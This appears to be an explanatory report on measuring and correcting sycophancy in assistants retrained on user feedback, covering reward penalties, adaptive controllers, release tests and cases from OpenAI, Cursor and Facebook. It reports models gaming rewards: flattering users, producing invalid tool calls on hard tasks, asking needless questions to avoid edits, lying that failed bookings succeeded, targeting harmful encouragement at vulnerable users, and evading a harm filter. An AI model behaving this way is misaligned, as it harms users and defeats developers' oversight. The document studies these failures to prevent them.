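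Removing all 1,000 pairs would still be risky, because the reward model would also learn from comparisons in which the user was right and the agreeing reply was better. It might then favour agreement even when the user is wrong. A filter can also miss the signal, as in the experiment described earlier in which models learned sycophantic agreement from pairs that showed no obvious sign of it. Filtering is probably most useful for a narrow behaviour that a classifier can recognise, and less useful for a general tendency to please.

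### The smallest penalty that stops an increase

A developer can leave the data alone and subtract something from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. Many penalties would stop sycophancy from rising, but a large one could also undo useful training. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that changes the result of training least. Their argument has four steps:

1. Work out which model training would produce without a penalty. In the earlier example, it agrees with false claims 33% of the time, up from 10%.
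2. Require the new model to agree no more often than the starting model did, which is 10% here.
3. Of all the models that meet this requirement, choose the one closest to the unpenalised model, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Show that ordinary training produces exactly this model if every agreeing response loses the same amount of reward.

That amount is

penalty = ln(average weight with agreement ÷ average weight without it) ÷ training strength

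or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The weights are those from the earlier section on measuring the push, e^(strength × reward). Subtracting the penalty from the reward divides the weight of every agreeing response by the same factor, and the formula picks the factor that makes the two averages equal. The odds of agreement then stay where they started.

Because the factor is the same for all agreeing responses, their probabilities relative to each other do not change. The same is true of the corrections. If training on the reward has made a clear, kind correction more likely than a blunt one, it remains more likely after the penalty is applied.

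In the example, the push is 1.5 in log odds, so at a training strength of 3.7 the full penalty is about 0.41 reward points. The table shows the effect of smaller and larger penalties.

| Penalty as a share of the reward gap | Remaining push | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 33% |
| One third | 1.0 | 23% |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 15.5% |
| All of it | 0 | 10% |
| Four thirds | −0.5 | 6% |

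If each round of training starts from the latest model, a partial penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it. A penalty that covers two thirds of the gap lets agreement rise to 15.5% after one round, 23% after two and 33% after three, if the push towards agreement stays the same. A full penalty holds the behaviour steady, so it is a version of the constant that engineers once set by hand.

The full penalty returns sycophancy only to the starting model's level, so if that model has drifted from 2% to 10%, sycophancy stays at 10%. To lower it, the developer has to increase the penalty. The penalty multiplied by the training strength must rise by the difference in log odds between the current level and the target. Moving from 10% to 5% takes another 0.75, for a total of about 2.25 in that round. After that, 1.5 is enough to stay at 5%.

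Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. It keeps average agreement at its starting level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose half the prompts have a push of 1.5, the other half have none, and agreement starts at 10% on both. A single penalty that keeps the average at 10% leaves agreement at about 16% on the first half and 4% on the second. If the first half consists of conversations about health or relationships, the model will be most sycophantic with the users who have the most to lose.

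The penalty also depends on a detector to recognise agreement during training, and on knowing which users are wrong. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse it implicitly by leaving out objections. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in five, and training applies the full penalty to the rest. Agreement rises from 10% to about 16%, and the detector now misses more than half of it. The detected rate falls from 8% to 7.5%, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement.

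Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty in full training. They point to experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and used the result to choose the best of several responses, which reduced sycophancy. This is encouraging, but selecting among finished responses gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a weak detector than training does.

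### A penalty that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty becomes wrong when the push changes. The alternative is to raise the penalty for as long as the behaviour exceeds a limit, using a rule such as

next penalty = current penalty + step size × (measured rate − limit)

with the penalty never allowed to fall below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a penalty as a price, which rises while the behaviour is over budget and can fall once it is safely under. Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier.

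Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that this rule is integral correction, in which the penalty is the running total of past gaps. If the limit is the starting model's own rate, the penalty should settle at the single value that Shapira and colleagues derive, with no need to calculate average weights.

The rule has the weakness described in the previous section. Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach a goal while keeping contact with hazards below a limit. In most environments, the rule alone made hazard contact overshoot the limit or swing around it. Adding a proportional part damped the swings while keeping performance high. A larger step size also removed the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots learned less. The integral part was still needed to eliminate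 violations in the long run.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the rule to a language model over three rounds of training. The researchers trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then raised the penalty on harm while the average harm score was above a limit. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and both human evaluators and GPT-4 also judged the final model more helpful. However, from the second round on, the researchers added new prompts written to provoke harmful responses, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the adaptive penalty.

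The team also compared one round of this method with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still did worse than the adaptive penalty. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), however, one well-calibrated fixed penalty met the safety limit with no unnecessary loss of helpfulness when the researchers selected the best of several responses. The main advantage of an adaptive penalty may therefore be that it finds the right value and adjusts as the push changes.

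The experiment closest to a developer's problem with sycophancy is about vouchers. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a customer service agent for food delivery, trained to satisfy simulated customers. Giving away vouchers pleases customers but costs money, so the team set a limit of 30% on how often the agent could offer one. These are the results for the smaller of two models in the harder version of the task:

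| Penalty on vouchers | Voucher rate | Customer satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adaptive, PID | 30.8% | 2.74 |

A simpler adaptive rule swung up and down and ended at 34.5%. Integral correction should eventually reach the limit, so either training stopped too soon or the rule differed from the standard one. The PID version came close to the limit and produced the most satisfied customers, but in the easier version of the task the same model ended at 34.6%. The larger model stayed below 30% in both versions. The comparison with a fixed penalty is weak evidence, because that penalty was evidently too strong and a smaller one might have done as well.

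These methods usually limit an average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that a limit on every response is hard to enforce with neural networks, so many researchers relax it. An assistant could then meet a 5% limit overall while agreeing far more often with a small group of vulnerable users. A developer could set separate limits for different kinds of conversation, each with its own penalty, but would need enough test prompts to measure each one reliably. Some researchers avoid adaptive penalties. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, replaces the adaptive penalty in *Safe RLHF* with a fixed one.

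The same rule can protect an instruction from later training. In *HIPO* (2026), the weight on following the system prompt rises when average compliance is below a threshold and falls when it is above. A developer could use this to stop retraining from cancelling an instruction not to flatter, which would make the system prompt a more durable correction.

An adaptive penalty normally operates within one training run. To get integral correction across rounds, the developer has to carry the final penalty over to the next round. If the penalty restarts from zero, nothing opposes the push at the beginning of each round while the penalty builds up again. The developer should also record the penalty along with the behaviour. If the rate of sycophancy stays steady while the penalty rises, the push is getting stronger, which the developer could not tell from the rate alone.

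### Replacing immediate ratings

All the corrections described so far leave users' ratings as they are. The most direct option is to base the reward on a signal that favours flattery less than users' immediate reactions do.

**Longer-term satisfaction.** After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising its process to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its statement doesn't define this measure or report any results. The choice of measure matters because return visits are a longer-term measure than thumbs-up clicks, but Zhu and colleagues' simulations suggest that using them as the measure also rewards agreement.

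Asking people later whether the advice turned out well seems more promising. The study of Claude conversations suggests that some users rate an assistant lower once they see the consequences. But such ratings arrive late, cover only a few conversations, and miss people who never discover the mistake.

**Independent raters.** People may reward sycophancy less when they rate answers to someone else's prompts, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets partly supports this but did not test it directly.

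Asking raters about each quality separately can also help. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preference became much more helpful but improved less in safety. By analogy, a developer could ask separate questions about accuracy and tone, so that a pleasant manner doesn't make up for a false statement. Using raters costs more than collecting clicks and produces far less data, which is a reason to keep user feedback for questions only users can answer, such as whether a reply solved their problem.

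**Written principles.** A language model can also score responses against rules that the developer writes. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since it avoids inheriting raters' biases. But principles control only what they cover, as the food delivery experiment shows. Its researchers scored each of the agent's turns on dialogue logic, empathy and compliance with business rules. When they trained on these scores alone, without customer satisfaction or the voucher penalty, the dialogue became more logical, but the voucher rate was 41.2%, higher than with no penalty at all. Satisfaction also fell to 2.42.

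Adding principles to user feedback doesn't necessarily cancel the push toward pleasing users either. OpenAI started from written principles, its Model Spec, and taught models to apply them partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the GPT-4o update still became sycophantic. Principles can correct the model only if following them earns more reward than pleasing the user when the two conflict.

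Raters may also be unnecessary. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method originally meant for surveys. Respondents give an answer and predict what others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than predicted. Here, several responses from one model to the same question take the place of the survey respondents. Training on this score reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the correct answers did. When the researchers left out the part of the score that rewards good predictions, the reduction disappeared, and they do not know why that part matters so much. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the method would not correct errors that don't come from sycophancy.

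### How Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction

Facebook's news feed offers a rare documented case of a company correcting the signal itself. The feed ranks posts by a score that combines many kinds of engagement. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used internal documents to trace how much an "angry" reaction counted:

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
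|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook gave the high weight to all five new reactions and did not single out anger, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out in its criticism of the article. The company wanted people to interact more, and took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like would indicate. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Managers still rejected proposals that year to lower the weight.

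After Facebook cut the weight to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The article doesn't give the size of these effects or the results of the earlier, partial cuts. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time, making "love" and "sad" worth two likes each and no longer counting single-character comments. The case therefore supports removing a harmful signal, but we can't tell from it how much each step contributed.

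People clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even if each angry reaction were weighted as five likes, the total would be only about 3% of the weight of likes. Angry reactions could still matter because they were concentrated on particular posts. Similarly, a developer shouldn't dismiss a feedback signal just because it is rare, since Meta AI's hearts were also rare and still changed the chatbot's tone.

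Facebook also tried to correct the ranking without changing the signal. If its systems classified a post as bad, they could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Halving a score is proportional in a different sense from the correction in the previous section, but it failed for a related reason, because nobody had matched the strength of the correction to the size of the scores it had to offset.

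Setting one signal's weight to zero leaves in place any other signal that rewards the same content. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported internal memos saying that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which also counted heavily in the ranking. According to Meta's *changes to news feed in 2021* (2021), Facebook began testing more direct questions that year about what people wanted to see more or less of. A developer who removes thumbs-up ratings from an assistant's reward but keeps return visits could face the same problem, so after removing a signal it is worth measuring again how strongly the remaining signals together favor the same content.

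## Deciding how often to correct and when to hold back an update

How often a developer corrects the model affects how far its behaviour drifts between corrections, whichever type of correction they choose. If each round of retraining adds 0.1 points of sycophancy and the developer can accept a rise of one point, they need to make a full correction at least every ten rounds, or at least every two if each round adds 0.5 points.

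This favours frequent correction, but it leaves less time to collect test results between corrections, so the measurements are noisier. The developer may also have to act on results from a version that users no longer have.

### Overshoot from old measurements

The earlier formula for proportional correction assumed that the developer measures the gap and corrects it in the same round. In practice, the next round of training may start before anyone has finished grading the last version's conversations. With a delay of one round, the formula becomes

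next gap = current gap + push − k × gap one round earlier

The gap still balances at the push divided by k, but it may swing widely on the way there, or never settle. Suppose a model has been 6 points above its target for some time, the push is 0.5 and the correction strength k is 0.8:

| Round | Gap without delay | Gap with one round's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −2.6 |
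| 3 | 0.7 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

With the delay, the second correction responds to the original gap of 6, although the first has already removed most of it. The model falls well below the target, where it might contradict users who are right, and then swings back above it.

We can find the strongest stable correction by assuming that each round multiplies the distance from the balance point by z. The formula then gives z² = z − k. When k is above 0.25, the solutions are complex, so the system swings around the balance point, and each round multiplies the size of the swings by √k. The swings die out only if k is below 1. The limit on k is 2 without delay and 2 × sin(90° ÷ (2m + 1)) with a delay of m rounds.

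| Rounds of delay | Strongest stable correction | Strongest correction without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

The delay that matters is measured in retraining rounds rather than days. If grading takes two days, a team that retrains daily is two rounds behind, and a team that retrains every five hours is about ten rounds behind. Feedback also pushes the faster team's system less in each round, but this helps only modestly. Suppose feedback adds one point a day and each team uses half the strongest stable correction. The daily team's system settles 3.2 points above the target, and the faster team's settles 2.7 points above it. To do much better, the faster team would also have to grade faster.

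OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a correction that came too late for the next model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and training had spread the habit to other responses. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The new model had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The reward was OpenAI's own and did not come from users' clicks, so this case is evidence about delay, not about what users reward.

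### How many conversations a test needs

To compare how often two versions show a behaviour, a developer needs about this many test conversations for each:

conversations per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally sycophantic and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which are both common choices.

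| Rates to tell apart | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 14.5% and 6% | 200 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% and 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5% and 5.1% | 750,000 |

The first row uses real figures. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026), an article on a Hungarian technology site, OpenAI's targeted tests found sycophancy in 14.5% of GPT-4o's responses and under 6% of GPT-5's. A few hundred conversations are enough to detect a change that large, but not a one-point rise. Informal checks are even less sensitive. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasted a reporter's five tests with users' complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. Even if 14.5% of replies were sycophantic, five conversations would contain none 46% of the time.

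The last row shows why comparing each version only with the one before is risky. Almost any test of practical size would miss a drift of 0.1 points per round, yet that drift adds up to five points after 50 rounds, which take less than 11 days at one round every five hours. Comparing every version with the same fixed version would reveal the accumulated drift. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of conversations needed. If the new version becomes sycophantic on 2% of prompts and stops being sycophantic on 1%, about 2,300 prompts are enough to detect the one-point rise.

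Correction also passes some measurement error on to the model. With 1,000 test conversations and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. Without delay, the model's true rate typically varies by that error times √(k ÷ (2 − k)), where k is the correction strength. That is about 0.26 points at a strength of 0.25 and 0.56 points at 0.8. One round's delay doubles the variation at a strength of 0.8 to 1.1 points.

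Averaging the results from the last ten versions reduces the noise, but the average reflects the model as it was four or five rounds ago. If the model is drifting by 0.5 points a round, the average understates the current gap by more than 2 points. Gentle corrections every round, with an occasional large test against a fixed version, are probably a better compromise than strong corrections based on small tests.

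### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, so more data would not have helped. OpenAI had combined several changes to GPT-4o, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how the company chose the version of ChatGPT it released. Engineers made many candidates and ran A/B tests on the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

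Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes the concerns more mildly, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it.

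| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April called the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon complained about unearned flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential.

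OpenAI says definitely that it added the thumbs reward, had no release test for sycophancy, and launched despite its testers' doubts. It is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model more sycophantic. It also "believes" that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would be the best way to find out how much that reward contributed.

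OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a small change in reward weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the correction. If the two weights add up to 1, the correction scores higher overall as long as the thumbs reward's weight is below 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the correction is ahead by 0.25 points, and at 0.45 it is behind by about 0.13.

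After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase for some updates, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and A/B tests, and announce updates more clearly, including their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to give users more ways to adjust its personality.

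### Why one rollback leaves the question open

The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour, but we can't tell from it whether some remained. A rollback restores the level of the older version, which may itself be above the target. If sycophancy was 2 points above the target in March and 8 points above it in late April, rolling back to the March version would still leave it 2 points above, even though users would notice a large improvement.

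Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Even an exact score for GG would describe only one version. Estimating the residual requires running the same test on many versions, before and after several corrections. Later reports don't include such tests. PCWPlus does not specify which version of GPT-4o scored 14.5%, and GPT-5's lower score doesn't show what repeated correction of GPT-4o would have achieved, because GPT-5 was a new model. In May 2026, a message quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* listed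 sycophancy among the areas improved in an update. OpenAI was evidently still working on the problem a year later, but this could mean that the behaviour kept returning, that some of it had never gone away, or that OpenAI had set a stricter target.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor can update and correct Composer far more often, through the five-hour cycle it described in March 2026, according to the newsletter Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson and colleagues explain that the cycle is short partly so that the model learns from feedback on its own responses or those of a very recent version. Older feedback would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, much like the overshoot described above. The feedback is also noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

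The team reported that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error. But if 80% of edits had stayed before and the increase is relative, about 7,300 edits per version would be enough to detect it, and Cursor probably had many more. A bigger concern is that two of the three measures are also training signals, so a problem that doesn't affect those signals won't show up in those measures either.

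Jackson and colleagues describe two such problems. Composer acts on a programmer's files by issuing commands called tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded examples in which a tool call was invalid. Training discouraged the kinds of attempts that failed on hard tasks but never penalized invalid calls, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, although the training process explains it without any intention by the model. They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

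In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one worse than making an edit, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The simplified Tab reward described earlier doesn't have this problem, because it favours making a suggestion once acceptance is likely enough. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed Composer's reward.

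Frequent updates helped Cursor respond quickly, but updating this often may become harder. Composer currently gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. That feedback should be clearer, since users will be judging finished work, but it will arrive later.

### Do users report behaviour they enjoy?

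Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wants, is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will notice when it doesn't happen. Each attempt therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that the team can use to fix the training system.

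This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, since a programmer can see that the task is unfinished. It is less convincing for behaviour that users like. A behaviour produces a bug report only if users notice it, dislike it, and do something the developer records. Someone who believes a model's flattery neither notices nor dislikes it, and may well click thumbs-up, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggested. Even in coding, users' reactions were not always enough, since Cursor discovered the fall in editing through its own monitoring.

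Jackson and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the reward captures what users want, so that a higher reward means a better model "by definition". That assumes away the main problem with sycophancy, which is that users may want it.

The GPT-4o case partly supports Cursor's argument. Vocal users objected, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But the A/B test had not shown the problem, because it measured what users liked on average, which a minority of angry users hardly affects. The March version, which Altman later described as too sycophantic, stayed in use. Complaints are probably best at revealing sudden, blatant changes, and are much less likely to reveal a behaviour that grows a little in every round while users get used to it.

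### A release rule

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour does not specify a threshold or who decides. A developer could fill in those details with a rule like this:

1. Before training, write down the highest acceptable rate of each behaviour.
2. Test every candidate on the same prompts, in new conversations, and report sensitive subjects separately.
3. Release the candidate only if the results rule out a rate above the limit.
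4. If experienced testers object, wait until someone has turned their objection into a test and run it.
5. Let a bad result in a user test block a release, but never let a good one overrule a block.

The limits in step 1 should stay fixed from one release to the next, so that slow drift cannot go unnoticed. They should also cover useful behaviour that might disappear, such as Composer's edits.

Sensitive subjects need their own limits because averages can hide large differences. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study from 2026 that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If a tenth of the conversations in a test were about relationships, a rise in their sycophancy rate from 25% to 35% would raise the overall rate by only one percentage point.

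Step 3 requires evidence that the new model's rate is below the limit. A small test makes it easier to pass the alternative rule, which many teams would find more natural, of blocking a release only if the new version is significantly worse. If the true rate rises from 5% to 6% and the team tests 1,000 conversations per version, it has only about a 16% chance of detecting the rise. Under step 3, with a limit of 6%, a candidate tested on 1,000 conversations would pass only if its measured rate were 4.8% or lower. A model with a true rate of 5% would then fail more often than it passed. With 3,300 conversations it would pass about 80% of the time, so a team that wants to release good models has a reason to run larger tests.

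A team also needs larger tests if it sets many limits. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. With 8,000 conversations per test, its chance of passing all ten would be about 90%. The team should count failed attempts too. A candidate exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but if the team submits 14 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is above 50%.

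Step 4 is a response to what happened with HH. Testers will sometimes be wrong, and a vague objection is a poor reason to block a release indefinitely, but Model Behavior's complaints about excessive validation and prolonged conversations were specific enough to test. If the difference was as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5, about 200 conversations per version would probably have been enough to detect it. Testing them might have set the launch back by a few days, a minor delay for a product that, according to OpenAI, 500 million people were using each week.

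When the evidence is unclear, someone still has to decide whether to hold back the update. The developer should name that person before the results come in and choose someone whose performance isn't judged by usage figures. If that person allows an exception, they should record the reason and the measured rate, so that nobody later mistakes the exception for a new limit.

People can't grade thousands of conversations every five hours, so a team like Cursor's would need an automatic test for each update and a larger human-graded test every week or so. Cursor already runs automated evaluations before each release and could add sycophancy to them. At about five updates a day, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly block an update roughly every four days. When an update fails, the team could repeat the test on new prompts, as long as it decides in advance how many repeats to allow.

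A release rule limits how much drift reaches users but does not reduce the pressure in training that causes it. If each round adds 0.5 points and the limit is one point above the current level, the third candidate will exceed it, and so will every later one that builds on it. The developer then has to change the reward or the data, which is inconvenient but makes the drift hard to ignore.

Some problems will get through anyway, so the developer needs to monitor the model after release and be ready to reverse an update. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In March 2026, the company took 13 days to release an update that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. The version kept for a rollback should have passed the release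 tests too. Otherwise, the developer may replace a very sycophantic model with a moderately sycophantic one, as OpenAI apparently did with GG.

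## Testing whether the behaviour is gone, undetected or ready to return

A model can pass every release test for sycophancy because the behaviour is gone, because it survives in a form or with a group of users that the tests don't cover, or because the correction suppressed it so lightly that a little more training on feedback would bring it back. Each case calls for a different response, so developers need further tests to distinguish between them.

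Running the same test on more conversations won't show whether the behaviour is gone, undetected or ready to return. If 300 conversations contain no sycophancy, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a test of this size would find none only about one time in 20. A larger test lowers that upper limit, but only for the kinds of conversation and sycophancy it covers.

### When a correction changes the form of the behaviour

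Integral correction brings whatever the detector measures to its target, and nothing else. Suppose an assistant pleases users in two ways, by praising their work and by leaving out objections, and the detector recognises only praise. Each round of feedback raises both by a tenth of the amount by which their total falls short of 5 points. In effect, users want 5 points of agreeableness and don't mind which form it takes. If both start at the same level, they settle as follows:

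| | No correction | Integral correction of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2.5 | 0 |
| Missing objections | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |
| Correction needed in each round | – | 0 |

The detector's score is zero, but the assistant is as agreeable as before. The correction has also fallen to zero. In the earlier examples, it had to keep running after the gap closed, which showed that the push from user feedback was still there. Here, users are satisfied because the assistant doesn't object, so their feedback no longer pushes praise up. A developer who recorded both the score and the correction would wrongly conclude that users had stopped rewarding sycophancy.

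If users instead wanted a fixed amount of each form, correcting the praise would leave the missing objections at 2.5. In either case, correcting the praise more strongly doesn't help. The developer has to measure the missing objections too, or change the feedback that rewards both.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, saw this kind of substitution when they retrained a language model repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Each round had three steps:

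1. The current model replied to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rated the replies.
3. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, uses separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The team kept training until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version because a developer would probably choose it.

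The conversations started from 128,000 invented situations of four types:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks |
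| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model was rather sycophantic about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risky acts, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though the method can only amplify variations that turn up by chance in the model's own replies and does not search for new strategies.

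### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded harmful replies. This is hard to believe in a therapy-style chat, where many users would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style part with a mixture of users. Some rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded good advice and came across as independent.

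Even when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while responding appropriately to almost everyone else. This also happened when these users were not described as gullible, so other differences in their backgrounds were enough for the model to identify them.

An average rate of harmful replies would hide this. If vulnerable users make up 2% of all users, and the model gives harmful replies to all of them and to nobody else, its overall rate is 2%, well within a limit of 5%. A random sample needs about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these users, and a single bad reply among 150 looks like an accident. A paired test is far more sensitive. The developer sends the same request twice, once with a vulnerable user's background and once with another user's, and compares the replies. For a difference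 as large as the one in this example, a few dozen pairs are plenty.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share. In a deployed assistant, the prompt contains information about the person who will rate the reply, and a memory feature may add details from earlier conversations. This is another reason to expect more problems from user feedback than from independent ratings.

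### Safety data, filters and standard tests

One of the two corrections the team tried was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour decreased only a little, probably because the two kinds of data barely conflicted. The safety examples taught the model how to handle harmful requests in general, while only the simulated feedback showed it how to treat these particular users, so the model could learn both.

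The other correction was to filter the conversations before training. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each one, and the team removed those labelled harmful. They tried four versions, including one with a list of written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

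In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" These questions kept users from finding out about the error, and the filter was less likely to flag them. A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, perhaps at the airport, but might never suspect that a question about the weather was hiding an error.

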